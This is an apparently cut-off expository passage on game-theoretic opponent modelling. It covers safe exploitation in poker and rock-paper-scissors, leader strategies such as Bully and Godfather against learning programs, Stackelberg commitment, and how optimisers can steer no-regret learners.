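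An equilibrium strategy is safe but does not take full advantage of weak opponents. Johanson and colleagues measured poker winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player who always folds loses 750 a hand. Their near-equilibrium program won 93 a hand against A60, a badly flawed program, while a strategy designed to beat A60 won 2,170.

### The risk of responding to a forecast

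To design such responses, Johanson and colleagues typically watched a program play five million hands, counted how often it took each action in each type of situation, and calculated a best response to those frequencies. The responses were very good against their own targets but usually bad against other programs. The one designed for A60 lost 701 a hand to another flawed program, A80, almost as much as it would have lost by folding every time. A response could also do worse against a program very similar to its target. S1239 and S1399 differed only in how long their designers had run the same calculation, yet the response designed for S1399 won about 30 per cent less against S1239 than the response designed for S1239 did.

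Their remedy, the *restricted Nash response*, is the strategy that does best against an opponent who follows the forecast with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the responder most. At p = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the forecast. Johanson and colleagues prove that, for p above zero, no equally or less exploitable strategy earns more against the forecast.

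Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. Suppose the ego agent forecasts that its opponent will throw rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Ego agent's strategy | Average payoff if the forecast is right | Worst average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper and scissors equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Rock one third of the time, paper two thirds | 1/6 | −1/3 |
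| Always paper | 1/4 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. It also does better than an agent that plays the best response, paper, in a third of its rounds and the equal mixture in the rest. That agent has the same worst case but gains only 1/12.

If p is 0.8, the middle strategy is worth 0.8 × 1/6 − 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.07, while the equal mixture and always paper are each worth 0. The restricted response is the equal mixture when p is below 2/3, the middle strategy when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper when p is above 8/9.

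In poker, Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100. They then tested each response against eight programs, including its target and the near-equilibrium program. One of the targets, PsOpti4, was an early near-equilibrium program.

| Strategy | Against its target | Worst result | Average over eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | −129 |
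| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | 85 | −23 | 43 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium program | 36 against PsOpti4, 93 against A60 | 0 | 56 |

The restricted responses avoid the heavy losses, but they still do well only if the forecast is roughly right. The response to A60 averaged 78 mostly because of its winnings against A60. Against the other seven programs, the response won about 7 a hand, while the near-equilibrium program won about 51 against them. An agent with no idea whom it is facing would do better with the near-equilibrium strategy.

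An agent can also learn during play which response works. Johanson and colleagues built a program that chose among four restricted responses based on its results so far, and tested it in matches of 1,000 hands. Against two opponents it had not been designed for, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A version that chose among four best responses instead did poorly against the same opponents.

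### Opponents that fake a habit

An opponent may also mislead the agent on purpose, which poker researchers call the "get taught and exploited" problem. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent could favour rock until the agent always throws paper, and then throw scissors every time. If the agent plays the equal mixture while it is learning, the opponent loses nothing by favouring rock, because every throw averages zero against that mixture. If the agent is already throwing paper, the opponent loses an average of 1/4 a round by favouring rock, but one round of scissors recovers four rounds of those losses. An agent that used the middle strategy instead would lose only 1/3 a round after the switch.

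Some simple learners are easy to fool in this way. *Fictitious play* assumes that the opponent draws its actions from a fixed mixture, estimates that mixture from past frequencies, and best-responds to it. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) cites earlier work on move sequences that look like such a mixture to the learner but earn the opponent more than the mixture would.

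For example, an opponent might repeat rock, scissors, paper. After the first rock, the learner throws paper and loses to scissors. It has now seen one rock and one scissors, so it throws rock and loses to paper. All three counts are then equal, and if the learner breaks the tie at random, the next round is even on average. The opponent averages 2/3 of a point a round, while the equilibrium strategy, which plays the three moves at random with the same frequencies, would average zero.

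### Exploiting an opponent without risking a loss

A restricted response limits the loss in each round, but those losses can add up over a match. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied how to exploit an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. As Damer and Gini describe the method, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy by default and risks only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it on average. A deceptive opponent therefore has to make real mistakes that benefit the agent before the agent takes any risk.

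In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this rule gives the agent nothing to risk, because no throw is a mistake against the equal mixture. But suppose a player who throws too late forfeits the round. An opponent who does this once gives the agent 1, which the agent can then risk. It could throw paper for one round or use the middle strategy for three, since either plan loses at most 1 on average. If the forecast is right, the single round gains 1/4 on average and the three rounds gain 1/2 in total. Poker has more mistakes of this kind, such as folding the best possible hand when facing a bet.

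Other rules accept a small loss to exploit opponents who offer no gifts. In Damer and Gini's description, Safe Policy Selection increases the amount the agent may risk in round n by 1/n, plus whatever the agent has gained. The 1/n additions total about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, or less than 0.01 a round. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves a stronger result for symmetric zero-sum games. Its method loses at most a constant amount however long the match lasts, while its winnings from an exploitable opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Another version of the paper requires the agent's cautious strategy to give every action some probability, as the equal mixture in rock-paper-scissors does.

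*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) uses a weaker standard for agents that have only an approximate equilibrium. The agent may exploit its opponent as long as it never does worse than its original fixed strategy would in the worst case.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports on a poker program that learned to exploit weak players in Leduc hold'em and still came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player. That result is weak evidence that the program is itself safe from exploitation, because an equilibrium player does not look for flaws. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws paper also breaks even against an equal mixture of the three moves, although it is as exploitable as a player can be. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses a better test in the same poker game, recording the highest exploitability that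 each method reaches over 800 hands.

Limiting the worst case can also be useless when the players' interests are only partly opposed. Damer and Gini consider an opponent with a punishing move that gives the agent the same bad payoff whatever the agent does. Every strategy then has the same worst case, so a safety limit excludes none of them, and the agent plays a best response to its forecast, however unreliable. In their method, the agent assumes that the opponent follows the forecast with some probability and otherwise best-responds to the agent's strategy. The agent therefore chooses its strategy partly by considering how the opponent would respond to it.

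## A leader that does not budge against a learner that adapts

In a zero-sum game, an opponent that learns a player's fixed strategy can use that knowledge only at the player's expense. But where their interests overlap, the opponent's best response may be exactly what the player wants, and the player can choose its strategy to encourage that response. Littman and Stone built two programs on this idea. They had in mind the US government's auctions of radio spectrum, where the law forbids bidders to make deals but some negotiated through their bids, by threatening to push up the price of licences a rival wanted.

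In their simplified auction, two bidders compete for two licences worth $4 each to either of them. Bidding starts at $1 and stops at $3. If each bids on a different licence, each makes a profit of $3. If both bid on both licences, every price rises to $3, chance decides who wins, and each expects a profit of $1. If one bids on both and the other on only one, the first expects $3.50 and the second $0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the bidders cannot resolve it by talking.

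### Bully and Godfather

The first program, Bully, works out how the opponent would best respond to each of Bully's actions. It then plays the action that earns Bully the most given that response, and never changes it. If M₁(i, j) is Bully's payoff and M₂(i, j) the opponent's when Bully plays i and the opponent plays j, Bully plays

i* = the i that maximises M₁(i, j*(i)), where j*(i) is the j that maximises M₂(i, j)

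The driver who never yields and the hunter who always hunts stag are both Bully. In the prisoner's dilemma Bully defects.

Godfather, the second program, looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels. It plays its half of the pair in the first round and after every round where the opponent played the other half. After any other move, it plays whatever holds the opponent to its security level. In the prisoner's dilemma this rule is tit-for-tat. In chicken it punishes by going straight, which limits the opponent to 1.5, although Godfather gets only 1 if both go straight.

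Littman and Stone tried both leaders against their two Q-learning programs, one with memory and one without. They added a fourth game, deadlock, in which cooperating always gives a player a higher payoff than defecting. The table gives each strategy's average payoff per round over 100 runs.

| Game | Two learners without memory | Two learners with memory | Bully against either learner | Godfather against a learner without memory | Godfather against a learner with memory |
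|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadlock** | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| **Stag hunt** | 1.43 | 1.66 | 2.85 | 1.39 | 2.81 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 2.95 |
| **Chicken** | 2.45 | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.85 | 2.95 |

The learners move at random in one round in ten, which accounts for all of Bully's shortfall. Half of these random moves match the learner's best response, so the learner departs from it in 5 per cent of rounds. In chicken, Bully's average payoff is therefore 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. The same calculation gives Bully's payoffs in the other games, so the learners had fully learned their best responses to Bully. The averages cover only the last 5,000 rounds, so they leave out the payoff Bully lost in crashes before the learner began to give way.

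A natural baseline for judging whether a leader exploits its follower is what the follower would earn against another learner. By that measure, Bully exploits the learner in chicken, where the learner earns roughly 1 to 1.4 less a round than the baseline. In the stag hunt, the learner earns 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.95 against Bully, about twice what it earns with another learner and slightly more than Bully earns. When Godfather plays chicken with a learner that has memory, each earns about 2.95 a round, which is 0.4 less than Bully earns and nearly 1.5 more than Bully's follower earns.

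Godfather depends on the follower understanding its threat. Against a learner without memory in the stag hunt, Godfather earned less than half as much as Bully. If that learner has been hunting hare, Godfather hunts hare in reply, so the learner gets nothing when it tries stag for a round. Bully always hunts stag, so the learner is rewarded the first time it tries stag.

### Two followers, or two leaders

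When two learners meet, each responds to what the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, both settle on defecting. In the stag hunt, they usually end up hunting the same animal, but nothing favours the stag. In chicken, chance tends to decide which of them yields, so a learner's average payoff is roughly 2.5, the midpoint of 1.5 and 3.5.

The learners with memory did surprisingly well together in chicken. Littman and Stone's preliminary explanation is that both yield for a while, until one of them tries going straight. That learner benefits until the other adapts, and then both go back to yielding. The cycle repeats every few dozen rounds.

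Two Bullies get a payoff of only 1 each in chicken and in the prisoner's dilemma, though they would do very well in the stag hunt. Two Godfathers would cooperate in every round of chicken, which makes Godfather the safer choice against an unknown opponent.

Bully therefore succeeds only if the other side adapts first. An opponent that realises this can refuse to learn for as long as possible, so who learns becomes another game of chicken. Littman and Stone also point out that a player may benefit from making a leader believe the player is too simple to be worth threatening. This offers no protection from Bully, because Bully repeats a single action that even a learner without memory can learn.

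A leader that knows the learning rule may do better than either program. Littman and Stone suggest teaching the learner without memory to cooperate, then defecting against it for several rounds before teaching it again. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) works out such plans by treating the learner's payoff estimates as a system the leader can steer. A leader can plan against no-regret learners in a similar way.

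### Committing to a mixture or to a threat

Bully always plays a single action, but a leader can often do better by committing to a mixture of actions, as in matching pennies. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that in two-player games with a finite number of actions, a leader who can commit to a mixture earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game played simultaneously. The same is true for any *correlated equilibrium*, where a go-between privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

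The result requires that the leader cannot go back on its commitment and that the follower observes the leader's mixture before moving and plays a best response. The simple form of the result also requires a *non-degenerate* game, in which a mixture of k actions never has more than k best responses. In other games, ties between the follower's best responses can make a range of payoffs possible for the leader. The bottom of that range is at least the leader's lowest Nash payoff, and the top is at least its highest Nash payoff.

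A small market game shows how much a leader can gain. Two firms choose how much to produce, and each earns more when the other produces less. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) used this game in an experiment, with payoffs in German marks. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower: low output | Follower: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: high output** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
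| **Leader: normal output** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, normal output gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The follower therefore also chooses normal output, and the only Nash equilibrium gives the leader 3.20 and the follower 4.80. If the leader commits to high output, the follower does better with low output (2.40 against 0.80), and the leader's payoff rises to 4.80.

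Now suppose the leader commits to high output with probability s. The follower earns 2.40s + 3.20(1 − s) from low output and 0.80s + 4.80(1 − s) from normal output, so low output is at least as good when s is one half or more. If the follower keeps its output low, the leader earns 4.80s + 6.40(1 − s). This falls as s rises, so the leader wants the smallest s that keeps the follower's output low. At s = ½ the leader earns 5.60 and the follower is indifferent. Raising s very slightly makes low output strictly better for the follower and barely reduces the leader's earnings.

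The follower gets 2.80, two marks less than in the Nash equilibrium, so by that baseline the leader exploits it. The follower still prefers the mixture to constant high output, which would give it 2.40.

According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if the leader's best commitment in a non-degenerate game is a single action, that action and the follower's response already form a Nash equilibrium. A best commitment that beats every equilibrium must therefore involve chance, which is why the best one here is a mixture. In Chicken, by contrast, "I go straight, you yield" is already an equilibrium, and Bully gains only by making sure the players end up there and not in the equilibrium where it yields.

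The same paper finds a gentler outcome in the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one, with a small bonus for whoever named it and an equal penalty for the other. In the only Nash equilibrium, both name the smallest amount allowed. The leader's best commitment gives both players the same payoff, close to the best they could jointly achieve.

Godfather commits to a rule for replying to the opponent, which earns it more in the prisoner's dilemma than committing to any mixed strategy could. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) gives a method for finding nearly optimal commitments of this kind when both sides know how many rounds there will be. The leader sets out a schedule of moves for both players and threatens to punish any departure from it. The follower's worst rounds come first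 and its most rewarding ones last, so the follower always has a reason to continue.

In 300 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a leader could set a schedule in which it defects and the follower cooperates for 199 rounds, and then both cooperate for the last 101. If the follower ever defects, the leader defects in every remaining round. The follower's best response is to follow the schedule until the last round and then defect, which earns it 0 × 199 + 3 × 100 + 5 = 305. Defecting from the start would earn it 300. The leader earns 5 × 199 + 3 × 100 = 1,295, or about 4.3 a round. The follower does slightly better than under constant mutual defection, but earns only about a third of what it would under mutual cooperation. If the cooperative rounds came first, the follower would collect their payoffs and then defect.

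### When the follower cannot see the commitment clearly

All these gains depend on the follower knowing what the leader has committed to. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight chance of error in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. In the market game, suppose the follower is certain that the leader will choose high output. If it then receives a report of normal output, it will assume the report is wrong and keep its own output low. But the leader can then choose normal output and earn 6.40. It is therefore not an equilibrium for the leader to choose high output for certain, and if neither player randomises, the only equilibrium is normal output on both sides.

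van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the conclusion depends on ruling out chance. When errors are rare, there is always another equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. If 1 per cent of reports are wrong, the leader in the market game chooses high output 99 per cent of the time. The follower keeps its output low after a report of high output, and about half the time after a report of normal output. This is just enough to remove the leader's temptation to switch. The leader earns about 4.78, compared with 4.80 under perfect observation. With 10 per cent errors it still earns 4.60.

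Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students in Berlin, who played five rounds, each with a new partner. With 1 per cent errors, 13 of the 20 leaders chose high output in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10 per cent errors, the number rose from 7 of 20 to 14, and in an extra session of ten rounds it rose from 3 of 11 to 9. Bagwell's prediction fits the beginning of the noisier sessions but not the end.

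Most followers treated the report as true instead of reasoning as Bagwell's argument requires. After a report of high output, followers chose normal output in only 16 of 212 cases. The leaders learned that committing worked. A few followers resisted even when they could see the leader's choice perfectly. In the second round of that version, two of them gave up 1.60 marks to punish a leader who had chosen high output, and one kept doing so in every later round. The drivers who stopped yielding to a robot car also show that people do not always remain good followers.

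Finding out what the leader did may also be costly for the follower. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's move gives both players the same payoffs as if the follower could not observe it. A follower who is already sure what the leader did will not incur that cost, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep the commitment. However, Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds that commitment may keep its full value when the follower can choose how accurate a signal to buy.

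Mixtures are harder to observe than single actions, because the follower has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of moves. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) proves that in most games that are not zero-sum, the ideal mixture loses its value if the follower is even slightly uncertain about these probabilities. The ideal mixture leaves the follower indifferent between responses, so an error in the wrong direction changes which one it chooses. The leader can avoid this by choosing a mixture slightly away from the point of indifference.

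In the market game, suppose the follower watches 20 moves and keeps its output low if at least half of them were high.

| Moves the follower has watched | Leader's probability of high output | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 4.28 |
| 20 | 70% | 5.23 |
| 100 | 50% | 4.13 |
| 100 | 60% | 5.39 |

A leader who commits to exactly one half does worse than one who always chooses high output. Longer observation does not help, because the follower's estimate still falls below one half nearly half of the time. If the leader instead commits to one half plus a margin for error, the margin can shrink as the number of observations grows, and the leader's payoff approaches 5.60.

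### Leading a teammate

A leader can use the same method to help a partner that has exactly the same goal. Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, consider two agents that have never worked together and cannot communicate, such as rescue robots from different countries, or a new trading program and an old one that its owner cannot modify. Both agents receive the same payoff. The designer controls agent A, and agent B plays a best response to A's recent actions.

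| | B plays b₀ | B plays b₁ | B plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays a₀** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **A plays a₁** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **A plays a₂** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The team has been playing a₀ and b₀ and earning 25 a round. It could earn 40 with a₂ and b₂, but the team's payoff drops if only one agent switches. Two agents that only respond to each other would therefore keep earning 25 indefinitely.

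Suppose B responds only to A's last action. A can jump straight to a₂. B is still playing b₀ at that point, so the team earns 0 for one round, and then B moves to b₂. Alternatively, A can play a₁ first, for 10. B responds with b₁, A moves on to a₂ for 33, and B then follows to b₂. Stone and colleagues measure the cost of a route by how far each round falls short of 40, including the starting round:

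- Direct route (25, 0, 40, ...): 15 + 40 = 55
- Gradual route (25, 10, 33, 40, ...): 15 + 30 + 7 = 52

The gradual route takes a round longer but loses less. Either route has made up its loss, compared with staying at 25, by the third round after A first moves. If the game might end before then, leading may not be worthwhile.

A teammate with a longer memory is slower to follow. If B responds to the mixture of A's last three actions, A has to play a₂ twice at a payoff of 0 before B switches, and the direct route costs 15 + 40 + 40 = 95. On the gradual route A needs two rounds of a₁ and then three of a₂ before B reaches b₂, which costs 15 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 7 = 96. The direct route is now slightly cheaper. (Stone and colleagues print 106 for the gradual route because they count the first round's loss as 25 instead of 15, but the order is the same.)

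The algorithm works backwards from the best joint action to find the route that loses the least payoff from any starting point. When B remembers one action, the route never needs more steps than the number of actions available to the agent with fewer, because A could cut out any loop that returned to the same row or column. A detour beat the direct jump from at least one starting point in 44 of 1,000 random games with three actions per agent, and in 928 of 1,000 with ten.

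Longer memories make planning much harder. The algorithm could solve games with 60 actions per agent in under 30 seconds on a laptop when B remembered one action, but only games with four actions per agent when B remembered five.

The best joint action for A to aim for also depends on how reliably B responds. In another example from Stone and colleagues, A can lead B to a joint action worth 100 or to one worth 99. If B acts at random 40 per cent of the time, the second is better, with an average payoff of 94.1 against 93.8, because A's action in it does better when B makes a random move. To plan this way, A has to know B's memory and its rate of random moves. The method also assumes that B will follow, and Stone and colleagues leave open what A should do if B is trying to lead as well.

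## Learning rules that can be predicted and steered

In the last example, teammate B kept changing its actions, but agent A could plan several moves ahead because B always reacted to recent play by the same rule. A player who knows a learning program's rule can also plan ahead, choosing each move partly for its effect on the program's later moves. Deng and colleagues call such a player the *optimiser*, and they ask how much it can earn per round in a long match against a no-regret learner.

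The learner's *regret* is how far its total payoff falls short of what it would have got by playing the best single action, chosen in hindsight, in every round. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret grows as √T, it might be 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, or 0.01 and then 0.001 per round.

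Whatever mix of moves the optimiser has played, at least one fixed action would have earned the learner its security level or more. In the long run, a no-regret learner does at least as well as its best fixed action, so it averages at least its security level. Nobody can exploit it by the strictest baseline, though the optimiser may still do very well.

### Earning the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser that knows the game can earn nearly the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can get from a fixed strategy when the follower best-responds. It plays the best such strategy with a small safety margin.

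In the market game from the previous section, the leader's best commitment is to choose high output half the time, which leaves the follower indifferent between low and normal output. If the leader instead chooses high output 55 per cent of the time, a learner in the follower's place earns 0.16 marks less on average from normal output than from low output. A learner whose regret after 10,000 rounds is 80 marks can therefore have chosen normal output in at most 80/0.16 = 500 rounds. The leader earns 5.52 marks when the learner's output is low and 2.32 when it is normal, so the leader averages at least 5.36 marks per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 5.60.

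The general proof follows the same steps. Let V be the Stackelberg value and b the response the optimiser wants. The optimiser plays its best commitment with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ it plays another mixture, against which b beats every other response by at least κ. Each round in which the learner plays something other than b then adds at least δκ to its regret. If its total regret is R, there can be at most R/(δκ) such rounds, a vanishing share of a long match. When the learner plays b, the optimiser's expected payoff falls short of V by at most an amount proportional to δ, which the optimiser can make as small as it likes. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of its other actions always does at least as well. Otherwise the optimiser might be unable to make b strictly better than the alternatives.

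In some cases, such as constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number, the optimiser cannot earn more than this. A no-regret learner earns about as much as a best response to the optimiser's overall mixture of moves, and the optimiser gets only what is left. The rock, scissors, paper sequence can beat fictitious play because fictitious play is not a no-regret method. It loses 2/3 of a point a round to that sequence, while any single throw would have averaged zero.

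The same limit applies when the learner has only two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, every round of cooperation adds at least 1 to the learner's regret, so the learner ends up almost always defecting and the optimiser earns about 1 a round. Tit-for-tat does no better against this learner, although it earned 2.95 against Littman and Stone's Q-learner with memory.

### A game where steadiness is the bait

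With three actions, an opponent can gain more from a mean-based learner. In a match of T rounds, such a learner plays an action with probability at most γ if that action would have earned over γT less so far than another, where γ is a small number that shrinks as T grows. Several standard no-regret methods are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which makes an action more likely the more it would have earned.

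In an example from Deng and colleagues, the optimiser chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell lists the optimiser's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus that in their version shrinks as the match gets longer.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the optimiser commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid, and the optimiser loses 2 a round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against Right, and it always gets 0 against Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

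Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner always play the action with the highest running total.

| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser earns | Learner earns | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
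| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The optimiser averages 0.9 a round. As the bonus for Left shrinks, the learner abandons Left sooner after the switch, and the average approaches 1.

The learner earns nothing overall. It has no regret, because Mid and Right would each have totalled 0 and Left would have lost 450. Its security level is also 0, and it would have earned 0 if the optimiser had played its best fixed strategy. Compared with that last baseline, a natural one for this game, the learner lost nothing when the optimiser earned its 900 points. But a player who had noticed the change and played Mid from round 551 would have earned 450 points more than the learner did.

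The optimiser gains by playing Top for 500 rounds and then switching to Bottom. The rounds of Top give Mid such a low total that it does not recover until the end of the match. The optimiser needs both stages, because playing Top throughout earns 0 and playing Bottom throughout loses 2 a round once the learner settles on Mid. It can set this schedule in advance and use it against any mean-based learner, without watching what the learner does.

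If the match went on, Mid would overtake Right and the optimiser would have to change again. Deng and colleagues treat choosing a schedule as steering a point. The point's coordinates are the learner's running totals, each of the optimiser's moves pushes it in a certain direction, and the learner's action depends on which region the point is in. They conjecture that against a learner with N actions, the best schedule needs at most N stages, which the optimiser plays once or repeats in a cycle. They left open how to find this schedule, and given the hardness result of Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, no efficient method is likely to work for every game.

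### Learners that check each action separately

A *no-swap-regret* learner meets a stricter standard, which groups the rounds by the action the learner played and compares that action with every alternative within each group. In the example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, and the optimiser played Bottom in all of them. Replacing Right with Mid in just those rounds would have earned 450, so the learner has large swap regret even though its ordinary regret is zero.

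A no-swap-regret learner could play Right in only a small share of the rounds where the optimiser plays Bottom, and would have to play Mid in most of them. With the same schedule, the optimiser would then lose about 900 points instead of gaining 900.

This standard limits the optimiser to about the Stackelberg value, V, in every game. Each action the learner plays must be close to a best response to the optimiser's mixture of moves in the rounds where the learner plays it. A leader who committed to that mixture could have obtained the same response, so the optimiser's average payoff in each of these groups of rounds is at most about V, and so is its overall average. An ordinary no-regret learner with only two actions is protected for the same reason. Its only possible swaps are to always play the first action, always play the second, or exchange the two, and the regret for exchanging them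 is the sum of the other two regrets.

A designer can convert any no-regret method into a no-swap-regret one, which protects against a clever optimiser, but learning still may not be a player's best choice. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) imagine two players who each announce an algorithm before a long match. If both choose no-swap-regret learning, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Either could instead play its best commitment while the other keeps learning, and earn its Stackelberg value. Both are therefore content to keep learning only if the equilibrium already gives each of them that value.

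The games from earlier sections give different answers:

- In matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma, two learners already get their Stackelberg values (0 and 1), so neither gains by stopping.
- In the stag hunt, the answer depends on where the learners settle. If both hunt stag they earn 3 each and have no reason to change, but if both hunt hare, either would do better by committing to stag.
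- In chicken, each player's Stackelberg value is 3.5, and no outcome pays both of them that much. At least one can always gain by refusing to learn.
- In the market game, two learners end up at normal output and the firm in the leader's position earns 3.20. It could earn nearly 5.60 by committing.

Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a Nash equilibrium in single actions, at least one of two no-swap-regret learners would gain by switching to a commitment. The rare exceptions include zero-sum games such as matching pennies. The paper also describes games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret learner never earns less, and may earn more, by using an ordinary no-regret method instead of a no-swap-regret one. The stricter guarantee rules out some patterns of play that would have earned that player more.

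How much an optimiser can earn against an ordinary no-regret learner depends on the learner's exact rule. For any game, Brown and colleagues can efficiently compute an upper limit on what an optimiser could earn against any no-regret learner, and they construct a learner whose schedule is designed to let the optimiser earn that much. But in some games where this limit is above the Stackelberg value, an optimiser can earn no more than the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner, because that learner almost never plays an action that is worse than another whatever the optimiser does.

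### When the optimiser does not know the learner's payoffs

So far we have assumed that the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs. If it doesn't, it has to infer them by trying different strategies and observing how the learner responds. A learner with a long memory responds slowly. The optimiser may have to play a new action long enough to outweigh all its earlier play before a mean-based learner shows its best response to that action. If each test has to be as long as all the earlier ones together, every test doubles the length of the match, and ten further tests make it about a thousand times longer.

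Brown and colleagues construct games in which this problem is unavoidable. The number of rounds the optimiser needs grows exponentially with the number of its actions against one mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. The no-swap-regret learner therefore concedes less to an optimiser that knows the game, but reveals its preferences sooner. Methods that keep regret low over every stretch of the match, not just over the whole match, also reveal the learner's preferences quickly.

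Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, show that the optimiser may never find out enough about an arbitrary no-regret learner's payoffs to steer it. They construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the optimiser uses, some no-regret learner keeps it a fixed amount per round below the Stackelberg value in one of the two games. The optimiser could steer the learner in either game if it knew which one it was in, but a learner can keep its regret low without revealing its payoffs.

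Steering becomes possible again if the optimiser knows enough about how the learner updates. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the learner has two actions and always shifts its probabilities towards whichever does better against the optimiser's last strategy. The optimiser can search for the mixture at which the learner changes direction. Each test halves the remaining range, so if the optimiser also has two actions, ten tests locate that mixture to within a tenth of a percentage point. In the second, the learner uses *mirror ascent*, which adjusts its probabilities by an amount that depends on the payoffs, and the optimiser knows the step sizes and the formula. The optimiser plays each of its actions many times, averages out the noise and calculates the learner's payoffs from the adjustments.

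Both methods assume that the optimiser sees the learner's probabilities, which a real opponent would rarely reveal. After the tests, the optimiser commits to a fixed strategy with a safety margin, as in the market game. A larger margin lowers the optimiser's payoff in every round, while a smaller one lets the learner make more mistakes. If the learner's regret over T rounds grows as √T, the best margin makes the optimiser's total shortfall grow as T^(3/4). Making the match 100 times as long therefore only cuts the shortfall per round to about a third. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rate is essentially the best possible against no-regret learners in general.

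### Two learners at once

*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) uses a small example to show that the guarantee of nearly the Stackelberg value can fail when the optimiser faces more than one learner. One learner chooses top or bottom and the other chooses left or right. Each earns 1 for top-left or bottom-right and 0 otherwise. The optimiser has only one action and gets 1 for top-right, −1 for bottom-left and 0 otherwise. In every Nash equilibrium between the learners, the optimiser averages 0.

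D'Andrea constructs two no-regret rules that repeat the sequence top-left, bottom-right, bottom-left. Every three rounds, each learner earns 2 and the optimiser loses 1. Neither learner has any regret, because its best single action would also have earned 2, but their moves are correlated, so the pair never settles into a Nash equilibrium. If the learners meet a slightly stricter no-regret standard, the optimiser can still guarantee itself close to what its best commitment would earn if the learners responded with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the optimiser.

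### People against learning programs

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether people find such strategies without being told the learning rule. Each person ran a firm that competed with one computer-run firm for 40 rounds. Both chose an output, and the price fell by 1 for every unit that either produced. As long as the price stayed above zero, a firm's profit was

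(108 − own output − other firm's output) × own output

In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 36 and earns 1,296. If a leader commits to producing 54, the follower produces 27, and the leader earns 1,458 while the follower earns 729. If both firms produced 27, each would earn 1,458, but either could then gain by producing more.

The computer used one of five rules, and the researchers added random variation to the four that were otherwise predictable. People knew they faced a program with a fixed rule but not which rule. 681 people took part, 50 of them in a laboratory in Bonn for money and the rest on the internet for a place on a high-score list. Repeat players added another 580 games.

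A companion paper, *Incentives for Subjects in Internet Experiments* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2008), estimated how much the opponent's rule affected people's profits in their first game. The last column converts these estimates to profit per round, relative to that of people who faced the reinforcement program.

| Program | How it chooses its output | Effect on the person's profit |
|---|---|---|
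| **Best response** | Best reply to the person's last output | +257 |
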